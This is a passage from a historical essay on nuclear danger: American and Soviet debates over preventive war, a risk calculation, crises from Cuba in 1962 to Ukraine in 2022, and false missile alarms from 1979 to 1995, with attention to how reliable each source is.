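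The government set out its reasons in NSC 68, a secret review of national strategy from April 1950. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the drafting. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the book *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. His team nevertheless rejected preventive war. They expected that the Soviet Union would not give in after an atomic attack and could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. They also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that even victory would not settle the contest of ideas. The paper stayed secret until 1975, so they did not include the moral objection to win public approval, although it was partly a prediction about public opinion. They did want American forces to strike first, if possible, once a Soviet attack was on its way.

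The idea of preventive war returned once the Soviet Union had thermonuclear weapons. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to bring on a war before the Soviet thermonuclear force became a real menace. Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this went against every principle on which the nation was founded. A National Security Council paper that December, and the version Eisenhower approved in January 1955, stated that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war and any act intended to provoke war.

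Some leaders objected to preventive war on moral grounds. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, and Ridgway objected in private, where he had little reason to feign moral concern. But no president ever had to choose between his principles and a preventive war that his advisers expected to win with few losses, so the documents cannot show whether moral objections would have been enough to stop one.

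### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy faced the same argument about a much weaker country. China had no bomb and no missile that could reach America, and its quarrel with its Soviet ally was worsening. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, quote an official who remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants. Declassified papers show that serious planning took place, though McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, dismissed the matter in 1988 as just talk. They also show that Bundy sought Soviet help against the Chinese programme.

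In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The list included propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, air attacks, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan, signed a covering note that called overt force "unrealistic", partly because China might sign a treaty and then break it. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether air strikes led to escalation or made China give in quickly.

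Kennedy therefore turned to the Soviet Union. That July his envoy Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. Khrushchev was not interested in any kind of action. He said that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because those who lacked it shouted loudest. He could also hardly join the Americans against another communist state while he hoped to keep the communist world together.

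In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, offered a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without the Chinese shooting them down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba that he had approved.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first civilian official to analyse the case for an attack in detail. In a study in October 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach America. In a second study, in April 1964, he found that a strike would gain perhaps four or five years. It might miss undiscovered plants, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases and rebuild underground. But a strike would also remove India's immediate reason to build a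 bomb, and perhaps Japan's.

Some officials thought this view too relaxed. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) includes a Pentagon paper from October 1964 that predicted any serious conflict with China by 1980 would put 100 million American lives at risk. George Rathjens, an arms control official, complained that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the effect on other countries. India's test of a nuclear device in 1974 supported his complaint.

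On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation that the United States let China test its bomb rather than attack unprovoked and alone. They left open striking if fighting broke out for other reasons, or acting jointly with Moscow. Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson's study too much credit in its title. The president received a short summary, but Burr and Richelson found no sign that he read the full study of an attack. He also faced an election within weeks and did not want the conflict in Vietnam to become a war with China.

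The strongest evidence against a strike emerged afterwards. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, but American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and thought they had found the reactor for it at Baotou. The Lanzhou plant had produced its first satisfactory material in January 1964, though Robert Johnson had thought it unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. Even a successful raid on Baotou would have risked a war without cutting off the bomb's uranium.

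### The Soviet soundings of 1969

Five years later the two superpowers had reversed roles. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, Soviet officials began to ask how other governments would react to an attack on China's nuclear plants. In August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would respond. The Americans gave no encouragement, and in September a senior American official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a massive breach of the peace. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport a few days later, and border talks began in October.

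Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack. If it was bluffing, the threat may have helped bring China to the talks. If it was serious, American disapproval is one likely reason it stopped, along with the danger of a long war against a huge country that had by then tested a hydrogen bomb. In both episodes, the state considering an attack sought the other superpower's consent and did not get it. If the two had agreed, they would have acted as a crude central authority over China.

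### How likely a later war had to be

The original argument for preventive war depends on numbers that its advocates rarely gave. Suppose a war in 1948 would certainly have killed *A* people and a later nuclear war would kill *B*. Let *p* be the chance of the later war without an attack in 1948, and *q* the chance of it after one. Attacking would kill fewer people on average only if *p* − *q* is greater than *A*/*B*.

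Harmon and colleagues' figure of 2.7 million deaths is a minimum for *A* if the attack went as planned, because it excludes the ground fighting that would have followed the opening bombardment. The Second World War had killed tens of millions in Europe, mostly in the east, so the table also includes 10 and 30 million. For *B*, Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war plans, later reported an official estimate from 1961 that a full American attack would kill about 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China. The table shows by how many percentage points a war in 1948 would have to reduce the chance of a later war to be justified.

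| Deaths in a 1948 war | If a later war kills 100 million | If a later war kills 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 million | 10 | 3.3 |
| 30 million | 30 | 10 |

These thresholds are lower than most opponents of preventive war would like. If a preventive war would kill 10 million people and avert a later war that would kill 300 million, it would reduce expected deaths as long as the chance of the later war was above about 3.3 per cent. The advocates therefore did not need a later war to be inevitable. A risk of 0.07 per cent a year is enough to pass that threshold in 50 years.

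An attack that only delayed the Soviet bomb would have done little to reduce the chance of a later war. Suppose that chance is 30 per cent over 50 years, spread evenly, and an attack in 1948 delays the bomb by five years. The chance falls to about 27.5 per cent, so the attack saves 7.5 million lives on average but kills 10 million people. To reduce the chance much further, the United States would have had to conquer and occupy the Soviet Union, then stop or supervise every other country that wanted a bomb, acting as the central authority by force for decades. Harmon and colleagues' findings give little reason to think it could have conquered and occupied the Soviet Union with the weapons of 1948.

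An ultimatum looks better than an immediate attack in this calculation, because an even chance of the Soviet Union yielding would halve both the expected deaths in 1948 and the threshold. Russell's change of mind that year therefore matters a great deal. Once he expected a refusal, the expected deaths from his policy were nearly as high as those from a war. The calculation also gives equal weight to the certain killing of millions, mostly people with no say in Soviet policy, and the uncertain saving of others later, a trade many people would reject even if the odds favoured it.

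### What survival does not prove

The advocates correctly expected that the monopoly would be short and that a later war would be far worse, but the war they predicted has not happened so far. Russell's list at Westminster School left out the actual outcome of more than forty years of armed coexistence until the Soviet Union dissolved. China also did not use the protection of nuclear weapons to attack its neighbours in the way Kennedy feared.

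The absence of a catastrophic war so far does not show that refusing to attack was the right decision, because a bad decision can still turn out well. If the chance of such a war was one in three, refusing to attack would still have had a two-in-three chance of looking wise today. Nuclear-armed states could also still fight the war that advocates of preventive war predicted. The better argument against those advocates, which could be made at the time, is that the United States had too few bombs, did not know enough about its targets, could not protect western Europe and had no plausible plan for the peace.

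The absence of nuclear war does count against the most confident predictions of it. If someone in 1948 thought it equally likely that the chance of nuclear war by now was 90 per cent or 10 per cent, they should now consider the lower figure nine times as likely as the higher one. Few people held views that simple, and the actual risk depends on what happened once both sides could retaliate, above all in the crises that brought them closest to war.

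## Crises between nuclear-armed states

Seven crises since 1962 offer the best evidence of how close confrontations between nuclear-armed states have come to nuclear use. The main questions about each are what the two sides wanted, which steps brought nuclear use nearer, what stopped them, and how reliable the sources are. Historians know most about the Cuban crisis because, as *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* recounts, they have transcripts of President Kennedy's meetings, Soviet files, and testimony from conferences where former participants from both sides compared memories.

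### Cuba: what the two governments wanted

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to base nuclear missiles in Cuba. Radchenko and Zubok's *Blundering on the brink* attributes this to resentment of American assertiveness in Europe and fear that Kennedy would invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Other historians give more weight to the Soviet shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The plan depended on secrecy, and the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who knew little about missiles, came back from Cuba believing that palm trees would hide them. Officers who flew over the sites in July found the trees 40 to 50 feet apart, too far to hide missiles. Their warning apparently never reached Khrushchev.

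An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962. Most of President Kennedy's advisers pushed him to bomb the sites and then invade, his aide Theodore Sorensen recalled in the Harvard Gazette (2007). Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged him to try back channels first and to consider trading away American missile sites in Europe, in a private memorandum quoted in Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022). Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October, and kept an invasion in reserve.

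### Warheads the Americans did not know about

An invasion would have been far more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers realized. Besides the missiles aimed at American cities, the Soviet force had 98 tactical warheads, for use on or near a battlefield: 80 for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified records, found that American intelligence detected no warheads during the crisis. Analysts mistook the cruise missiles, which could have destroyed the American base at Guantánamo, for conventional coastal defences.

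The officers in Cuba could physically fire the tactical weapons, but whether they had permission is disputed. In September the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had a draft order that would have let them use these weapons against an American attack if they lost contact with Moscow, but he never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped to plan the operation, said in 1992 that the commanders received the same permission orally. Radchenko and Zubok, quoted in Haas's *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), doubt this. They describe a Kremlin meeting on the night of 22 October that ended with an order to the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, not to use any nuclear weapon unless Moscow told him to. Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed the ban five days later in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962).

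The National Security Archive takes the second telegram as a sign that Moscow feared unauthorized use, and concludes that Soviet troops would almost certainly have fired tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans had landed. That conclusion is too confident, because the troops had orders not to fire them and kept the warheads apart from the missiles. But a general about to lose his whole force might have disobeyed those orders, and nothing physical would have prevented him. The evidence has also changed considerably. In 2007 the Harvard Gazette still put the number of tactical missiles at nine and treated the commanders' authority to fire them as established.

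### Two U-2s on 27 October

That Saturday Major Rudolf Anderson flew a U-2 over Cuba for more than an hour, and Soviet air-defence units asked for permission to fire. Pliyev, who had kidney disease, had gone to rest after a sleepless night. His deputy, Stepan Grechko, did not know what to do, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. With Pliyev still away, Grechko and another general allowed the units to fire, and two missiles brought down the plane and killed Anderson. Malinovsky (1962) explained in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev* that the units shot the plane down to keep the Americans from getting the photographs. In a telegram the same day, Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement was emerging.

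Moscow had sent its ban on nuclear use less than two hours before Soviet missiles hit the American U-2 over Cuba. The ban did not cover ordinary anti-aircraft missiles, and officers on the spot could have started a war by firing them. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that American aircraft would bomb any missile site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy put the attack off.

Meanwhile another U-2 pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had flown to the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and at about noon in Washington he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and two American F-102 fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to meet him (National Security Archive 2008, drawing on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs).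 *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues 2014) points out that although only the president could authorize the use of these missiles, a pilot alone in the cockpit could fire one by pressing a few buttons. The Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, did not hear that the plane was missing until 1.41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it had strayed. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet side could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

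The times come from maps and memoranda written during the crisis, so this account is solid. Later recollections have been less reliable. An air force general recalled in 1975 that McNamara ran out of a meeting shouting that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the hotline did not exist until 1963. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, Kennedy said there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word".

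### Submarine B-59

The best-known incident of the crisis has some of the weakest evidence. Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each with a nuclear torpedo. (Lewis and colleagues give three per boat, but Soviet planning papers specify one.) On 27 October, American ships hunting one of them, B-59, dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments, carbon dioxide at several times the normal level, and sailors fainting.

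The accounts of what happened next differ:

- Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-intercept team, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun while the boat was still submerged. Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, and other officers, mainly Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
- In the version that Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine, gave in 2012, the crucial moment came after B-59 surfaced that night. American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and fired past the boat. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.
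- Arkhipov described the aircraft and more than 300 shells. He said that a captain might instinctively have dived and treated the firing as war, but left out both the nuclear torpedo and his own part.

National Security Archive (2022) adds that the captain's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Peace News, summarizing the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that the preparations continued until Arkhipov shouted for them to stop. It also reports that B-59 had received the American notice explaining the signals, while Lewis and colleagues say that no submarine commander had. Ketov was not on the boat, and none of the crew members who later described the order had witnessed the exchange on the bridge. American deck logs record the practice charges and the surfacing, but not what Savitsky said.

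The captain of B-59, frightened and exhausted, probably believed briefly that he was under attack and called for his nuclear torpedo. It is much less clear how near he came to firing it. Lewis and colleagues say that a launch from B-59 required the agreement of three senior officers, rather than two as on the other submarines, so Arkhipov's presence probably mattered. The popular claim that he saved the world also assumes that a nuclear attack on American warships would have led to a general nuclear war. It might well have, but Kennedy would first have had to decide how to respond.

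On another of the submarines, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov had his torpedoes readied mainly for show, because he worried that the political officer would report him as reluctant to fight.

### The trade, and Kennedy's odds

On 26 October, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, which baffled Kennedy's advisers, according to the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*. The message containing that demand, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, also welcomed steps to keep the two countries' ships apart, which U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, had helped to arrange. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed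 within months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would remove his missiles. Historians disagree about how much the private promise mattered, because he had already turned back ships carrying missiles and was looking for a way out.

The two governments hid the trade, and for about 25 years most Americans believed that Kennedy had won by firmness alone. The public also did not know that the tactical warheads stayed in Cuba after the settlement. The Soviet government first planned to leave them there, and its envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining weapons. He changed his mind in November after finding Castro impossible to control. When Castro begged to keep the warheads, Mikoyan falsely told him that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer. The last warheads left on 1 December.

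Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". Since Sorensen published the remark in *Kennedy* (1965), people have quoted it as the chance of nuclear war, but it was Kennedy's impression of what the Soviets might do. Kennedy's adviser Bundy wrote in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as large as one in a hundred. Kennedy did not know about the tactical warheads or the torpedo on B-59, or how anxious Khrushchev was to settle. The weapons should have raised his estimate, and Khrushchev's anxiety should have lowered it. Two men at the same meetings differed by a factor of at least thirty, so neither figure deserves much weight.

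### The alerts of 1973 and 1983

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. In the first days, when the war was going badly for Israel, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration blast in case it was needed. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* counts this among twelve contexts since 1945 in which leaders seriously contemplated using nuclear weapons, though the story depends largely on one ministerial aide's memory.

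The United States and the Soviet Union had their own crisis at the end of the 1973 war, when Israel had surrounded an Egyptian army. Moscow wanted to rescue its ally, and Washington wanted to keep Soviet troops out of the region. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed sending a joint force and hinted that he might act alone if Washington refused. While President Nixon slept, his senior officials raised American forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Egypt then dropped its request for superpower troops. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended meetings in the Kremlin, wrote in *Inside the Kremlin during the Yom Kippur War* (1995) that the alert puzzled Soviet leaders, who decided not to respond. If he is right, the danger that night was modest, mostly because Moscow chose not to match the American move.

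In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were very bad. The KGB had been searching since 1981 for signs of a surprise attack, and in September a Soviet satellite system had falsely reported incoming missiles. Moscow did not want to be caught unprepared, and some Soviet air units in central Europe went on higher alert during the exercise. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, saw signs of this and chose not to raise his own side's alert level.

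A secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" during the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer. The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used records from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that Soviet officers knew it was an exercise and that the leadership did not expect an attack. An American intelligence estimate had reached much the same conclusion in 1984.

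There is good evidence that some Soviet units went on alert during Able Archer, but nobody has produced a document showing that Soviet leaders feared imminent war. The episode therefore looks like less of a near miss than its reputation suggests. It still shows that one side can take nuclear precautions that the other side's leaders barely notice.

### India and Pakistan

In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops secretly occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Pakistan wanted to reopen the dispute over the territory. India sent in its army and air force to retake the heights but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Bruce Riedel, then an adviser to President Clinton, wrote in *American Diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2002) that American intelligence saw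 Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons for possible deployment. Clinton confronted Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, on 4 July, and Sharif agreed to withdraw. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the Pakistani army, later denied that his country had a working means of delivering the weapons at the time, though both he and Riedel had reasons to tell the story as they did.

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India bombed what it called a terrorist camp inside Pakistan. Pakistan responded with an air raid, and its forces shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. Indian air defences also shot down one of India's own helicopters by mistake. Mike Pompeo, then the American Secretary of State, wrote in *Never Give an Inch* (2023) that an Indian counterpart told him Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for a strike. According to Pompeo, Pakistan's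 army chief denied this and thought India might be preparing its own. Pompeo spent the night persuading each side that the other was not preparing a nuclear strike, and Pakistan soon released the pilot. No public evidence confirms that either side prepared nuclear weapons, but their suspicion of each other would have been dangerous even if both were wrong.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 went further. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held territory on 7 May to punish groups it held responsible. Pakistan wanted to show that it could respond, and claimed to have shot down several Indian jets. On 10 May India hit air bases that included Nur Khan, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but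 the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. The announcement may have been a deliberate hint of the kind Schelling described. A ceasefire followed that afternoon. American officials claimed credit for it, while India said the two armies had arranged it directly.

Later that month senior generals on both sides told Reuters that the fighting had not come near nuclear use. They had an interest in appearing in control, but nobody has published evidence against their account. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction for the Stimson Center, had to rely mostly on official claims and press reports.

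### Ukraine, autumn 2022

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but its main suppliers do, and Russia's nuclear threats were partly aimed at them. Russia wanted to keep the land it had seized and limit Western help, while the United States wanted to support Ukraine without fighting Russia. As Ukrainian troops advanced in September 2022, President Putin promised to defend Russian territory with every available weapon and said he was not bluffing. Soon afterward he declared four more Ukrainian regions to be Russian. In October his defence minister told Western governments that Ukraine was planning to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb", and American officials feared that this claim was a pretext for escalation.

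Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50 per cent if Ukraine trapped the Russian force at Kherson. The force was never trapped, because it withdrew across the river in November 2022. American officials had also warned Moscow privately, and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats. William Burns, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk, but American officials repeatedly said they saw no sign of Russia moving nuclear weapons. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Washington. Without Russian records, no one can tell whether the warnings changed Putin's mind or he never intended to use nuclear weapons.

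### What case studies can establish

In the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of these crises, neither leader ordered the most dangerous acts. Michael Dobbs told the broadcaster WUSF's *On The Brink* (2008) that by the end Kennedy and Khrushchev were "pretty much on the same side", and that the real risk came from chance events. This supports the accident theorists. The leaders' conduct fits deterrence theory, since Kennedy delayed a reprisal and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles when either could have continued the confrontation. But fear of a large conventional war would also have made them cautious, so their caution does not refute Mueller.

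Misread signals made several of the crises worse. A practice depth charge sounds much like a real one from inside a submarine, and the planners of the Able Archer exercise had designed it to resemble the start of a nuclear war. Private talks helped because a leader could make offers in secret that he could not risk making in public, but they also left outsiders with a false idea of what had worked.

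The United States also helped restrain crises in South Asia, because it could put pressure on both India and Pakistan. This was the closest any of these crises came to having a central authority. No outsider had comparable influence in a quarrel between the superpowers. But the United States could also decline to help. On 8 May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance called the fighting between India and Pakistan "fundamentally none of our business", though two days later American officials were working for a ceasefire.

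Bennett argues that studies like these can trace how states might come to use nuclear weapons, and that a fuller list of close calls would help to set a lower limit on the risk. The first claim is right. The second also requires some idea of how often close calls lead to war, because a count alone does not give a probability. The list is also skewed, because researchers pick crises that look alarming and governments hide others. Lewis and colleagues warn that little is known publicly about incidents in China or North Korea.

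If each serious crisis had a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear war, seven independent crises would still have about a 48 per cent chance of all passing without one. If the risk were one in a thousand per crisis, that chance would be over 99 per cent. Historians could find the same cautious leaders, private channels and stray aircraft in either case.

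## False alarms and accidents with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are also dangerous outside a crisis, when leaders may not know they are at risk. A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening, which could lead to *inadvertent nuclear war*, a war that a state starts because it wrongly believes it is under attack. An aircraft carrying nuclear bombs can also crash and could set off an accidental nuclear explosion.

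### From sensor to president

The American warning system of about 1980 is the best documented. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, something that fools one should not fool the other. Senators Hart and Goldwater called this cross-check fundamental to the design in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They also described a permanent trade-off, because a system sensitive enough to catch every launch will also react to harmless sources of heat.

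A missile from a Soviet silo would take about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15. A missile from a submarine off the coast might leave only three to seven minutes.

The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres. These four posts settled doubtful cases by conference call, at three levels:

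1. In a *missile display conference*, the duty officers compared what they saw.
2. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order precautions to help forces survive.
3. A *missile attack conference* brought in the president. By October 1980 there had never been one.

The president's options at that point included *launch on warning*, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This is meant to save the missiles in silos, whose positions the enemy knows. The alternative is to wait and rely on the second-strike force, mainly submarines. The country could lose hundreds of missiles by waiting, but nobody can recall a missile launched on a false report. National Security Archive (2019) describes successive administrations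 keeping a prompt-launch option, and a directive in which President Reagan valued launch on warning as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain".

The policy's critics inside the government included Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom to say that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. A radar had actually detected a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

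### November 1979: test data on live screens

Five weeks later, on 9 November, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but didn't get one for lack of funds.

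The alarm went no further than the threat assessment conference because the radar sites detected no missiles. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to decide with confidence that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Some submarine attacks would give less than eight minutes' warning.

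*Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) ranks this among the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. They had an interest in saying so, but their account is supported by the fact that the radars detected no missiles. Low tension with Moscow also made it easier to doubt the warning.

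The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting and was disturbed by what he saw as American complacency about false alerts.

A famous story about Brzezinski comes from one of these alarms, but it is unclear which. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other sensors had detected nothing. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the story to November 1979, but that alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time. Lewis and colleagues date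 it to June 1980. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and may have combined two or three incidents.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2.26 a.m. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles from Soviet silos. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly landed. These times and numbers come from a declassified account at the National Security Archive.

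Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible sequence, and different posts had different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still escalated to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. If that was his aim, the choice was odd, because such a conference sets precautions in motion. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

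Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. SAC sent its crews to their bombers again.

The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged correctly when the machines failed. That conclusion is fair but leaves out that SAC had acted on one display that its own direct feeds from the sensors contradicted, and that NORAD had no screen showing what it was sending to the other command centers. NORAD then added such a screen and took the missile counts out of the test message. The Joint Chiefs told commanders to confirm a warning before raising readiness, according to a Pacific Command history that the National Security Archive published. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American precautions on their own screens and respond in kind, setting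 off a chain reaction, a defence official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked the system's warnings. He judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

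*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a likely cause of the September 1983 false alarm. The Soviet satellite watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that it would see rocket plumes against dark space. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up, and high clouds over Montana could reflect sunlight into the sensor. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite with a different view, so that at least one would be free of reflections.

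The alarm stopped at the first human check, but it is much less certain how much depended on Petrov. Forden and colleagues think the warning may have gone automatically to the General Staff, whose officers seem to have been telephoning him for information. They also write that Petrov took no action, while Lewis and colleagues write that he reported a false alarm to his superiors. Both accounts rest largely on interviews he gave later.

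Petrov's report would have passed through at least three levels of command before anyone decided how to respond, and someone at one of them might well have also concluded that the alarm was false. As far as outsiders can reconstruct Soviet procedure, a satellite warning could at most have led to a preliminary order that made forces ready to retaliate. They would not have launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. On that view, Petrov made a good decision under pressure but probably did not save the world single-handed. However, frightened leaders might not have followed written procedure after an officer confirmed an attack. Petrov's reasoning also had a weakness, since an enemy hoping to kill the leadership first might begin with only a few missiles.

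### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who saw something resembling a missile from an American submarine. They had reason to take even a single missile seriously, because one warhead exploding at high altitude might blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

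This alarm reached a higher level of command than the other three. As David Hoffman recounted in the *Washington Post* in 1998, it reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase through which he could authorize a nuclear launch. The alarm ended within minutes, when tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Nobody has shown that he considered a launch, and relations with Washington were good, so the evidence does not support the claim that Russia came within minutes of nuclear war.

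### What the totals include

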